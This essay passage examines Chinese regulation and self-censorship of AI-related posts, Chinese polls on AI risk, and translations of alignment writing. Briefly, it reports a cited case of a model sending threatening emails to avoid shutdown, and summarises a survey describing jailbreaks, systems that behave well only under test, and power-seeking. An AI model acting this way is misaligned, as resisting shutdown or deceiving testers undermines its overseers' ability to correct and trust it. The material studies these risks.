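A platform that objects to a post can delete it, restrict or close the account, or show the post to fewer people. Outsiders can hardly detect reduced distribution because the post stays online, and in a coverage study it would look like a lack of interest. Reduced distribution could explain some of the low view counts for early posts on *AI 2027*, although most of those posts came from small accounts that would have had few readers anyway.

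The person writing the summary may cut the theft before publishing, even if nobody has told them to, because they would lose their readers and income if their account were closed. This is self-censorship, leaving something out in advance to avoid punishment. It leaves no order or deletion notice for a researcher to find.

### Rules on content made with AI

Reports of a Chinese crackdown on "AI content" usually concern posts made with AI rather than posts about AI. Since September 2025, people who publish AI-generated material have had to label it. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The offences included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fake incidents. Someone who posts about human extinction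 does not break the labelling rule if they write the posts themselves or label them as AI-generated.

On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists its targets as disinformation, content that harms minors, distorted versions of classic books, and muddled low-grade material that officials call "digital swill". Officials would also check whether AI models had the proper registration, safety reviews and training data. By 2 September the CAC had removed more than 5.61 million items, penalised over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). The CAC named Zhihu, Bilibili and Tencent among the platforms that had strengthened their controls, for example by improving recognition software and expanding databases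 of faces and voices.

These are the largest enforcement figures on AI in 2026, but the cases that the CAC published are not evidence that China suppresses worry about AI, because none of them concerns an opinion about AI. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng* lists them at length. They include fake disaster footage, celebrities' faces on sexual videos, and "poison cartoons" aimed at children. The one Bilibili account in the list had posted AI-made horror and violence. Other accounts had promoted software that posts comments while pretending to be a person. The CAC picked the cases as warnings to the public, however, so they are not a fair sample of the 5.61 million items.

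The police publish more detail about individuals. On 24 November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security released ten cases of rumours made with AI, which ITHome (2026) reprinted in full. A user surnamed Ma made a fake video of people fleeing as the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsed, and added that it was safer to stay at home. Others invented a flood at a night market, a norovirus outbreak that closed schools, and a student whose exam paper somebody had swapped. Three of the ten people or groups faced criminal measures, which can include detention before trial, and the other seven received administrative penalties. Global Times (2026) described several of the cases in English and presented them as part of the "Clean Internet 2026" campaign. All ten cases involved deception about specific events or people.

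ITHome reports that the ministry counted a little over 170 cases of rumours made with AI tools in the first half of 2026, and that more than 190 people were punished. It also gives a ministry total of over 11,000 cases by September, but that figure covers "AI-generated and other" online rumours, and most of those cases probably had nothing to do with AI.

WeChat's limits on automated posting affect how foreign essays reach Chinese readers. Under platform rules updated on 27 March 2026, accounts may not use AI, scripts or other automated tools to replace people in writing and publishing. According to etnet's *微信打擊公眾號AI自動化創作，多平台相繼整治AI生成內容*, WeChat forbids using AI to generate, rewrite, splice or copy content in a way that is detached from a real author's expression, and also forbids tutorials on how to do it. Penalties range from reduced reach to a ban.

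An account that fed English essays into a language model and posted the results unread would break this rule. A WeChat representative told Zheng (2026, *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside*) that the company supports tools that assist human work, so an editor could still use the same model for a first draft and then correct it. The motive for the rule seems commercial. Zhang (2026, *WeChat restricts AI-generated content, stresses role of human creators*) connects the change with viral claims that a couple had earned two million yuan in a year from an account run by AI. Most of the money reportedly came from 299-yuan deposits the couple charged other users.

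WeChat also removes AI-altered versions of classic films and cartoons on the broadcasting regulator's instructions. Jiemian News (2026) reports that WeChat took down 1,735 such items in November 2026, a very small number for a platform with more than a billion accounts.

### The campaign against panic and pessimism

The CAC also regulates the emotional tone of online content, which could affect what people say about AI. The Chinese text of the 2020 rules lists promoting "positive energy" (正能量) as an aim. *China's fears over the economy and its Gen Z 'lying flat'* (Confino, 2023) described a campaign against pessimistic short videos. On 22 September 2025 the CAC announced a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". In February 2026 it again listed negative sentiments as a target, alongside the misuse of AI, according to *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle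 AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026).

Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* gives a detailed English account of the September notice. It mentions AI only as a tool for making violent images look shocking or glamorous. One has to apply the notice's wording to the kinds of posts people write to see whether it could cover warnings of AI catastrophe.

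A sourced summary of *AI 2027* is hard to fit under the "fear and anxiety" part of the notice, which deals mostly with fabrication, such as false reports of disasters, forged government announcements and rumours passed off as inside information. A forecast does not claim that anything has happened. But the CAC also objects to sensational conspiracy theories, and to people who pose as experts and use anxiety about jobs or education to sell courses. Someone who falsely claims to have worked at OpenAI and tells parents that their child will be unemployable without an expensive AI course would closely fit that last description.

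The part on pessimism is broader. In it, the CAC condemns absolute statements such as "hard work is useless" and "education is useless", and the use of isolated bad cases to spread a world-weary outlook. "Why study, when AI will do your job?" closely resembles these examples. A post arguing that people will lose control of superintelligence and can do nothing about it might also count, though an official would have to interpret the notice loosely, because it is about exaggerating existing social problems. The same warning would be easier to defend if it ended with a call for safety research, because readers would then have something to do.

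The 2020 rules could also apply to AI Era's doomsday headline. It could easily count as overstated, especially as the article ended by quoting sceptics, yet two large news sites carried it.

An official who wanted to punish a warning of AI catastrophe could find wording in the published rules to justify it. No published case seems to show the CAC using the rules this way. That is weak evidence of tolerance, because the authorities publish few cases and often give no reasons.

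In one of the best-known penalties of September 2025, the authorities restricted Zhang Xuefeng on the first day of the campaign. Zhang, an education influencer with 65 million followers, often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. Shijie Wang writes that Zhang lost access to all his accounts, while Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) describes a milder penalty, a temporary block on gaining followers. Nobody announced a reason, so observers had to guess. Shijie Wang thinks it was probably the talk about jobs, while Index on Censorship also mentions a leaked video in which Zhang promised money for an invasion of Taiwan.

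The restrictions ended on 22 October. In his first livestream afterwards, Zhang said that every university subject "has great potential" and that graduates from any field could find satisfying work. The case shows how a penalty can change what somebody says in public. Penalties also affect people who were never punished. A writer who wants to discuss AI and unemployment cannot tell whether Zhang's offence was pessimism about jobs or a remark about war, so the easiest way to be safe is to avoid both subjects.

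In the weeks before the campaign, several smaller creators who recorded lives of odd jobs, cheap hostels and internet cafés disappeared from their platforms. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* reports that administrators at Douyin and Bilibili cited "content violations" without explaining them. One of the creators, "Xiao A is online", often looked cheerful in his videos, but this evidently did not protect him.

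Officials also use the charge of "creating anxiety" to protect particular policies. In February 2026 the CAC and the health insurance authority punished accounts that had attacked the government's bulk purchase of medicines. According to another etnet report, some had invented a mass withdrawal of imported drugs from China, and some were selling health products or insurance to the people they frightened. The authorities had good reason to act against the false claims, but their announcement also treated "stigmatising" the policy as an offence. AI is also a government priority, and the same legal reasoning could support a campaign against people who "stigmatise AI", though nothing suggests that the CAC has planned one.

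### Removed posts and official warnings

The clearest report of removals concerns self-driving cars. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) says that crashes have attracted wide attention online, "only for posts to be censored". The article gives no figures and does not say whether the platforms acted on instructions. It suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as an engine of the economy. It also says that state media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement, a kind of ridicule that can discourage people from speaking even when no posts are removed.

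Posts about crashes were at a disadvantage compared with essays on superintelligence because they could anger many people at once, concerned accidents that had already happened, and could damage a Chinese company. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026), part of a campaign to improve the online business environment, targets the "malicious hyping" of information about companies. A carmaker could try to use it against critics. It is unknown whether any has done so over a crash, or how many posts about AI extinction or AI job losses platforms have taken down.

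Official documents treat loss of control as a legitimate subject. On 15 September 2025, experts working under the CAC's guidance published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which includes preventing loss of control (防范失控) among its principles. One week later, the CAC announced the campaign against panic and pessimism. Given the framework, it is very unlikely to regard every mention of losing control of AI as harmful pessimism.

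The New York Times reports that Xi Jinping told a meeting of Party leaders in early 2026 that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". *AI deluge on WeChat* (Wolfenstein, 2026) reports that Xi also called AI a "double-edged sword" in July 2026. That report needs confirmation because it appears on a business blog and its source is unclear.

Such statements probably make the subject safer. An editor who has to justify an article on 失控 can point to the country's leader and to a government framework. This protection is limited because 失控 can refer to many things. Xi gave his warning when officials were worrying about jobs, mental health and, in the newspaper's words, the Party's "grip on power". An official who uses the word may mean a society that AI has made hard to govern, so official approval may not cover a writer who uses it to mean a machine that resists its operators.

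How freely people can write about AI risks also depends on whose system they are discussing. State-led accounts promoted hashtags about OpenAI's loss of control, but that does not show that a WeChat author could speculate as freely about a Chinese military system, or about officials who ignored a warning from a Chinese laboratory.

### Why writers left things out

Chinese summaries of Western essays often left out discussion of the race with China or criticism of the Communist Party. The state may have ordered these omissions, or writers and editors may have made them out of caution or because they thought readers would not be interested.

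There is little sign that the state gave a general order to remove these passages. Under such an order, outlets of all kinds should have cut the same passages at about the same time, platforms should have deleted versions that kept them, and the authorities would probably have blocked the originals. Hardly any of this happened. *AI 2027* stayed accessible in China without special software, Zhihu users openly discussed its treatment of China, and some WeChat accounts published the whole of Amodei's 2025 interview, including his views on export controls. Two large news sites did carry a timeline that omitted China, but both took it from AI Era.

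The evidence counts against a general ban, but a narrow order, which would normally be secret, remains possible. If a propaganda official had telephoned two news sites and asked them to leave China out, the essay would still have been accessible and the Zhihu thread would still have existed.

Caution by writers and editors should produce a more uneven pattern, in which people with more to lose cut more and those who keep a sensitive passage look for ways to disguise it. A busy commercial site has more to lose than an anonymous Zhihu user with one answer. The known cases fit this well. Liu Wei used "East Big" as a disguise, for example, and Wall Street News left out a paragraph about the Party.

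This explanation can fit almost any outcome. It can attribute a large outlet's cuts to a cautious editor, and a small outlet's decision to keep a passage to an author with less to fear. It would be weakened if large commercial accounts regularly printed the most sensitive passages in full while hobbyists removed them. Apart from the accounts that published the Amodei interview, most known examples show large accounts cutting such passages and hobbyists keeping them.

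If editors were cutting material because readers lacked interest in it, they would drop long, technical or dull passages whether or not they were sensitive, including in places without mainland censorship. Some omissions fit this explanation, such as the harmless section on science that the Bilibili uploader dropped and the theft missing from the Taiwanese column. But Zhihu readers were obviously interested in the race with China, since complaints about it ran through the whole thread, and the phrase "large state entities" did not save the translator any space.

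An editor can have several of these reasons at once, and can delete a passage that is risky and might also annoy patriotic readers without working out which reason was decisive. Caution is the best explanation for omissions that are small, precise and politically sensitive, but a much less certain one for gaps in short summaries.

Drafts would help more than another collection of published articles. If Wall Street News still has a first translation that contains the missing paragraph, somebody removed it later and could explain why. A comparison with commercial Chinese-language outlets in Singapore or Taiwan would help answer the question of reader interest if it covered more than one column.

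### Censorship as a sign of Beijing's priorities

A study of the first reactions to *AI 2027* proposed using censorship to gauge how seriously Beijing takes AGI. The study predicted that if the leadership came to see AGI as vital to national security, foreign forecasts would be blocked more consistently, and discussion and official messages at home would become more uniform. It suggested that the free circulation of *AI 2027* might mean AGI was not yet a national security priority.

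Censors sometimes reveal what their superiors are worried about, but leaving *AI 2027* online is weak evidence of whether officials believe in superintelligence. They might not believe in it, or they might believe in it but never have heard of the essay. They might also quite like a foreign story in which an American company loses control of its AI.

The essay's early audience was also small and made up mostly of technology enthusiasts. The researchers pointed out that Chinese censors concentrate on content that could mobilise large numbers of people. The essay is therefore a poor test of how censors would treat the subject if millions of people were angry about it.

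Governments also don't hide everything they consider important. Chinese officials constantly promote the "AI+" plan, which, according to The New York Times, aims for AI to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Reports of removed posts about car crashes therefore don't show that Beijing cares more about crashes than about superintelligence. That could be true, but the reported removals have simpler explanations, since crashes have victims and companies to blame.

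The proposal depends above all on knowing who made the omissions. If editors made most of them, the pattern shows what editors think will get them into trouble. They may be working from the last campaign or a colleague's bad experience, and they may be wrong about what the leadership wants today. The researchers recognised this and wanted to find out at which level the censorship occurred, but nobody has yet done so for these essays.

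A sudden change in which posts stay online would be more informative than the current patchy evidence. If saved copies showed that posts about AGI had disappeared from Zhihu, Bilibili and WeChat within a few days, while posts about chatbots stayed up, individual caution would be an unlikely explanation. Observers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a diplomatic summit. Policy documents and spending on computing power are more direct evidence of how the Chinese government views AGI.

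### How different topics fare

The table combines the published rules and reports with the examples from Chinese coverage and threads. "Softened" includes passages that writers left out or made vaguer. A topic can have more than one label because people treat it differently in different places.

| Topic | Treatment | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How quickly AI may improve | Openly discussed | AI Era's timeline, Zhihu answers and both Bilibili videos on *AI 2027* |
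| AI escaping human control | Openly discussed | AI Era's article on two large news sites; official warnings about loss of control |
| Loss of control at American companies | Openly discussed | State-led accounts promoted hashtags about OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in |
| The race between the United States and China | Openly discussed on Zhihu, often softened in articles | The 2025 Zhihu thread; AI Era's timeline |
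| Chinese theft of an American model | Often softened | Absent from AI Era's timeline; kept on Liu Wei's blog, which calls China "East Big" |
| Amodei's criticism of the Communist Party | Softened | "Large state entities"; the paragraph missing from Wall Street News |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Openly discussed, with some posts removed | The New York Times, without figures |
| Job losses caused by AI | Openly discussed; removals unknown | Weibo posts on job anxiety; the CAC's objection to claims that education is useless |
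| Human extinction caused by AI | Openly discussed; removals unknown | Coverage of Bernie Sanders's warnings; no published penalty for such a post |
| Loss of control of a Chinese military or government system | Unknown | Neither a prominent discussion nor a documented removal |

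## Surveys of Chinese attitudes to AI risk

In large international polls, Chinese respondents are among the most optimistic about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the anxious posts in the older Zhihu sample. Much of the difference comes from the questions the pollsters asked.

### Two large polls about benefits

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) reprints the results in its *AI Index Report 2026*. Respondents said whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". According to Asterisk, more than 85% agreed in China and less than 45% in the United States. The Chinese figure fits earlier data, since 78% agreed in 2022 and Stanford HAI reports a rise of nine points by 2025. Ipsos supplied the 2025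 data for China separately and may not have included them in its own published reports, so the Chinese sample may be hard to check.

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey 48,340 people in 47 countries, with just over a thousand in each. The survey ran online from November 2024 to mid-January 2025 and asked how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally". In China, 69% said the benefits were greater. Only Nigeria had a higher share, at 74%, and the share in the United States was 35%. According to a summary of the Chinese results by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 10% thought the risks were greater, which leaves about a fifth who saw the two as balanced.

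The samples matched national statistics on age, gender and region, with exceptions in some countries. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys can still overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, though the differences between countries remain after the researchers control for age and education. Roughly nine in ten of the Chinese respondents used AI tools at least every few months, so the sample probably underrepresents rural people who have never used a chatbot.

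Neither question measures belief in catastrophe. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Respondents assigned to healthcare were weighing earlier cancer diagnoses against the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The Ipsos statement is about products and services, so it might make people think of a map app that recommends restaurants. Someone who expects twenty years of better medicine but also sees a one-in-twenty chance that people later lose control of AI could honestly give the optimistic answer to both questions.

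Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 specific risks, but these did not include extinction or loss of control. The nearest item was "system failure". Concern about the 13 risks was lower in China than in any other country, though still 67% of respondents. More than a third must therefore have been concerned about the risks but expected the benefits to outweigh them. Job loss was the main worry in China, or tied for first, whereas people in most countries worried more about cybersecurity or losing human contact.

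### Extinction, loss of control and a pause

In October 2023 Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reviewed what was known about Chinese public opinion on the most advanced AI. It found very little, and the surveys were outdated and small, with questions that were often imprecise. One survey suggested that both the public and AI scholars saw artificial general intelligence as a risk to human existence but still wanted it to be developed.

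In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organisation run by Zeng Yi, surveyed 566 people in China online within about a week of the letter and published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). Of the respondents, 27.4% supported the proposed pause, and another 5.7% wanted to pause research on all large models. A further 30.6% opposed a pause, and 29.5% did not believe one would work. This last group may include people who would have liked a pause but thought nobody would keep to it.

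In the same survey, 86% of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society, and 33% supported some kind of pause in AI development. At least 19% must therefore have supported a pause even though they expected the effect to be positive.

Supporters of a pause mentioned systems that nobody can explain, loss of control, threats to human existence and the enslavement of humanity. The centre did not publish how many people gave each reason, so the survey does not show how common these fears were. It attributes one comment, about competition between nations, to 0.15% of participants, which would be less than one person.

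The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI. In early April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, 92% knew about large models and 85% had tried a product that used one. Many worked in AI. Among those who worked on large models, 45.7% opposed the pause, but 81.4% wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance, as did 90.8% of the whole sample. If the questionnaire used 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", some respondents may have been thinking of data leaks or forbidden content.

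A better source on extinction is the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024), which also appeared on the Alignment Forum, an English-language site for AI safety research. Two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), online boards open only to current students, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. They based several questions on American polls by the polling company YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities, most of them about a year older. *Survey* gives these results:

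| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support a pause of at least six months | 35% | 51% (Rethink Priorities); 58–61% (YouGov) |
| AI could end human existence | 17% agree | 44% very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% (Rethink Priorities) |
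| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% (Rethink Priorities) |

The researchers conclude that the students were less concerned about AI than Americans and Europeans. The answers on extinction and a pause support this, but the last row of the table is evidence against it, since a smaller share of the students than of the American adults said they worried little or not at all. The comparisons are rough because they set students at two elite universities against adults of all ages, and because the answer options differed. A student who thought extinction possible but unlikely could have either agreed or disagreed in the Chinese survey.

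The students' answers about extinction also depended on how the researchers asked. Nearly 64% disagreed that AI might threaten human existence. When asked to rank possible causes of extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them, more students put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance. These answers are compatible, because a person can think a disaster unlikely and still fear it more than the other risks listed. Depending on which result it cited, a newspaper could report that Chinese students dismiss the risk of extinction or that they fear it.

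Four in five students thought AI would do more good than harm. As with the 2023 respondents, some of them must also have supported a pause, and students who held both views made up at least 15% of the whole sample. Sixty-one percent of the students disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

The evidence has therefore improved since Concordia AI's review, but unevenly. The 2025 polls have much larger and broader samples, but their published questions on benefits and risks do not cover loss of control. The student survey's questions are clearer, but its respondents are a tiny elite. Asking a national sample the student survey's questions would be far more useful than another poll about benefits.

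### Explanations for the optimism

One explanation is that AI is already useful to people in China. The New York Times cites driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots that save patients from queuing, and free access to leading models. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people find AI interesting and helpful, and the article adds that unemployment and inequality still feel remote. The polls partly support this explanation. In the summary by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 82% of Chinese respondents had experienced or observed benefits from AI, but 51% had experienced or observed harm, compared with an average of 43% across all 47 countries.

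Wider use of AI does not reliably make people more optimistic about it, either. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022. Between then and 2024, the share of employees there who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%.

Another explanation is China's experience of economic growth. The New York Times quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops online while delivery drones fly over her flat. To people with such memories, AI may look like one more improvement. Respondents in other emerging economies also tended to be optimistic, with half thinking the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. But respondents in Nigeria were even more optimistic than those in China,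 and Nigeria has had nothing like China's growth, so growth cannot be the whole explanation.

Asterisk interprets the same history more darkly. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in China's state sector, while other people, mostly on the coast, were quickly getting rich. Many people came away with what the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. Asterisk sees this fear in the 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and in the retirees and office workers who queued outside technology companies in 2026 for engineers to install an AI agent called OpenClaw. People kept installing it despite several official warnings about its security.

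On this account, people who agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may partly mean that anyone who ignores it will fall behind. The courses and queues are good evidence that many people were anxious to keep up, but they don't show how many poll respondents felt that way. Most undergraduates in 2024 were born after the worst of the layoffs, so direct memory of them can't explain the students' optimism. If fear of falling behind does explain it, the students must have learned that fear from their parents or from more recent competition for jobs. A poll could separate this fear from enthusiasm for AI by asking whether people would still want AI if nobody else were using it.

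The Chinese government has also promoted AI heavily and presented the technology as under its control. Some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones. In the Melbourne study, 69% of Chinese respondents considered current safeguards sufficient, compared with 43% across all countries. People who were satisfied with the rules also tended to trust AI more. The correlation was strong (0.67), but it does not show that confidence in the rules causes trust in AI, because people who already like AI may see less need for new rules. Official promotion doesn't always succeed. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a cheerful pop song from 1999, as "New Bot", but it was not a hit. Listeners went back to the original and lamented in the comments that such an optimistic era would never return.

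Respondents may also be reluctant to admit fear. The authorities have campaigned against pessimistic posts, and some people may be as careful with pollsters as they are online. The student survey gives some evidence against this. The students had to use their WeChat IDs to collect payment, but they still chose surveillance as the most concerning risk of AI, which is a politically awkward answer in China. If they were willing to say that, they had little reason to hide a fear of rogue AI.

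A list experiment would test this properly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I am afraid of what AI will do". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an individual answer. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the extra statement.

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects warnings from prominent academics, officials and executives in China, mostly about wasted investment, exaggerated claims and jobs. A few go further, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Turing Award winner, who has spoken of "existential risks" from language models and cited a model that sent threatening emails to avoid being shut down. Fu chose the examples to show scepticism, so they are weak evidence of how common it is, but they show that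 a respected figure can raise the subject in public.

### Why Zhihu looks more worried

In the older Zhihu sample, posts that stressed the risks of AI outnumbered those that stressed its benefits by about two to one. In the Melbourne poll, Chinese respondents who thought the benefits outweighed the risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by about seven to one. Self-selection could explain some of this gap, since people who are happy with an AI translation app have little reason to write an essay about it. But self-selection would have to be very strong to explain all of it. If optimists wrote only about benefits and pessimists only about risks, a pessimist would have to be about fourteen times as likely to post as an optimist.

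The gap is much easier to explain if optimists also write about risks. An engineer who would tell a pollster that AI's benefits outweigh its harms might still answer a Zhihu question about unemployment with a warning. A researcher would count the answer as stressing risk and the pollster would count the engineer as an optimist, both correctly. The search term "AI ethics" probably also favoured worried posts. Zhihu users' education is a less likely cause, since four-fifths of the students at Tsinghua and Peking University expected more good than harm.

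The Zhihu posts also date from before ChatGPT, and the polls from after it. More recent threads can still be gloomy on specific questions. *China on AI Job Loss*, a ChinaTalk article by Stephen G., describes reactions to a Beijing arbitration case from December 2025. A technology company had dismissed an employee because AI could do the job, and the arbitrator ordered it to pay 791,815 yuan in compensation. State media reported that the ruling would give workers peace of mind. Many Zhihu users replied that most employees would never go through arbitration, so a company that broke the rules risked little more than the severance pay it already owed. Their complaints were about employers and weak labour law, and someone who shared them could still have told Ipsos that AI products do more good than harm.

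## Translations of alignment writing and what is known of their readers

Most people who answer Chinese polls about AI have probably never read the arguments for fearing a loss of human control over it, many of which are in English. The material available in Chinese comes from commercial publishers, institutes, volunteers and, more recently, translation software. Hardly any of these sources publish readership figures.

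### Books, newsletters and a lecture series

CITIC Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Chinese in 2015, which helps explain why WeChat authors cited it so often before ChatGPT. Other readers met its argument second-hand, through writing such as a 2021 article on the risks of AGI by the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen and several colleagues. They used Bostrom's book to summarize possible approaches to alignment, and acknowledged that the subject had received little attention in China.

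Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* argues that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. In a 2020 LessWrong post called *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?*, a user asked why such a relevant book had no Chinese edition. One commenter explained that a local publisher usually decides that a book will sell, buys the rights from the foreign publisher or the author, and hires a translator. The commenter suggested persuading a publisher by offering to buy 1,000 copies as gifts.

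The Chinese edition of Russell's *Human Compatible* has the main title AI新生, roughly "AI: new life", which drops the idea of compatibility with people. Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both endorsed it. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. A volunteer's translation posted online would have had little chance of such support.

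*Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits a growing group of people who work on China and global problems with helping to support the commercial translations of *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (危崖, "dangerous cliff"). Ord's book is about threats to humanity's survival.

By 2022, Concordia AI had run what it called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China, with speakers including the researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. It had translated some alignment texts into Chinese to advertise the lectures. It is unknown how many people read the translations.

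There is also a Chinese version of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research papers, and one of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. In 2023 one Chinese writer begged foreigners never to translate the novel, saying Chinese readers would find it excruciating, but then learned that a translation already existed and had quite good reviews. The same writer thought Chinese people were generally open to AI safety but put off by its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many early English-speaking advocates of AI safety belonged to that movement.

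Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, spent around $950,000 on about 40 grants to people who translated such material part-time or managed translations. It ended these grants in November 2023 and began looking for people to work full-time hiring translators and checking their work. Its list of 13 languages of interest included Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese but not Chinese. The list was not meant to rule out other languages, but Open Philanthropy advised caution with some, which it did not name, for political reasons.

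### The Peking University survey

Chinese readers can also start with a 2024 survey by Ji and colleagues, a team of Chinese researchers. It condenses their much longer English survey into 21 pages for beginners. The team runs a website with tutorials and collections of papers.

Ji and colleagues say that nobody has a generally accepted standard for measuring alignment, and propose four goals of their own. They call them RICE, after the English initials:

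- **Robustness (鲁棒性)** means that a system keeps to its proper goals in unfamiliar situations and under attack. A chatbot fails this test if it refuses a harmful request but complies when the user rewords it as a "jailbreak".
- **Interpretability (可解释性)** means that people can understand the reasoning inside a system. Watching its behaviour is not enough, because a dishonest system could behave well during a test.
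- **Controllability (可控性)** means the opposite of loss of control. It has to hold during training as well as in use, even on tasks that people find hard to judge.
- **Ethicality (道德性)** means that a system upholds human norms and values, for instance by not injuring people or discriminating against a group.

Interpretability is partly a means of checking the other three goals, and the survey also lists it among the methods for testing a system. Ethicality is needed because a system could meet the first three goals and still faithfully serve a cruel owner.

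The survey describes alignment as a cycle. "Forward alignment" (前向对齐) trains a system to meet a set of requirements. "Backward alignment" (后向对齐) tests the result, sets rules for its use and revises the requirements for the next round. For example, a system might learn to seek people's approval instead of following its developers' intentions. Both goals can lead to the same behaviour during training, so the mistake may only show in a new situation. Testers can look for it by trying to make the system misbehave, which is called red teaming (红队测试), and the developers can then retrain the system.

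Ji and colleagues also explain how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. In one method, two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They compare this to a game of Go, where a spectator may be unable to tell who is ahead from one position but can find out by watching to the end. The method rests on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, and they warn that some questions may be too complicated for any human judge. The survey also covers Russell's proposal for a machine that is unsure what people want, so a student can learn about it without finding the book.

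The four goals and the cycle are the team's own framework, but most of the research it organises is in English, and the Chinese wording sometimes reflects this. 鲁棒 (lǔbàng) imitates the sound of "robust" with characters that mean "crude" and "stick". Elsewhere the survey uses 稳健性, an ordinary Chinese word for steadiness, for the same quality. In one sentence, the team hopes that the values in AI systems will become 未来可证, literally "provable in the future", which makes little sense unless it translates "future-proof".

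A more misleading error appears in the introduction, where the survey writes 权利 (rights) instead of 权力 (power). Both words are pronounced quánlì. A beginner would learn that badly aligned AI may seek rights rather than power. The survey uses the correct word later.

### Readers and machines

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* gives the only precise readership figure for a full translation. It found one complete Chinese version of *AI 2027*, credited to Google's model Gemini 2.5, with 105 views. It gives the same number for the Bilibili walk-through by 7okis, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

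The Zhihu thread had more than a thousand times as many views as the translation. jeanne_ and eeeee took this as a further sign that Zhihu users were reading the English original. Some may have read AI Era's summary, or opened the original website and had their browser translate it. Browser translation leaves no public view count, so the translation's 105 views do not show how many people read *AI 2027* in Chinese.

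Commercial translations probably reached far more people. Wall Street News has a large audience for its nearly complete translation of Amodei's January essay, but Duff gives no separate view count for it. Among texts written in Chinese, an interview about AI safety in the magazine Sanlian Life Week (三联生活周刊) had more than 100,000 views on WeChat by 2023, according to the interviewee.

Machine translation has clearly reduced the need for volunteer translators. A complete Chinese version of *AI 2027* was available within weeks but went unread, whereas AI Era used a dramatic headline and its millions of followers to draw readers to its own summary. One translation is thin evidence, especially as nobody seems to know how its publisher promoted it, but it suggests that selection and distribution now matter more than translation.

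Readers also need explanations, as the English version of *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment* shows. The practitioner who wrote the Chinese original discusses a book from which Liu Yongmou took his definition of alignment. The English version, translated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives the book's title as *Human Compatible*, and a note tentatively identifies it as Russell's work. That identification is probably wrong. Russell's book came out in 2019, but the practitioner gives the date as 2020, and the definition closely matches one in Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which was published that year. The Chinese edition of Christian's book is called 人机对齐, "human-machine alignment".

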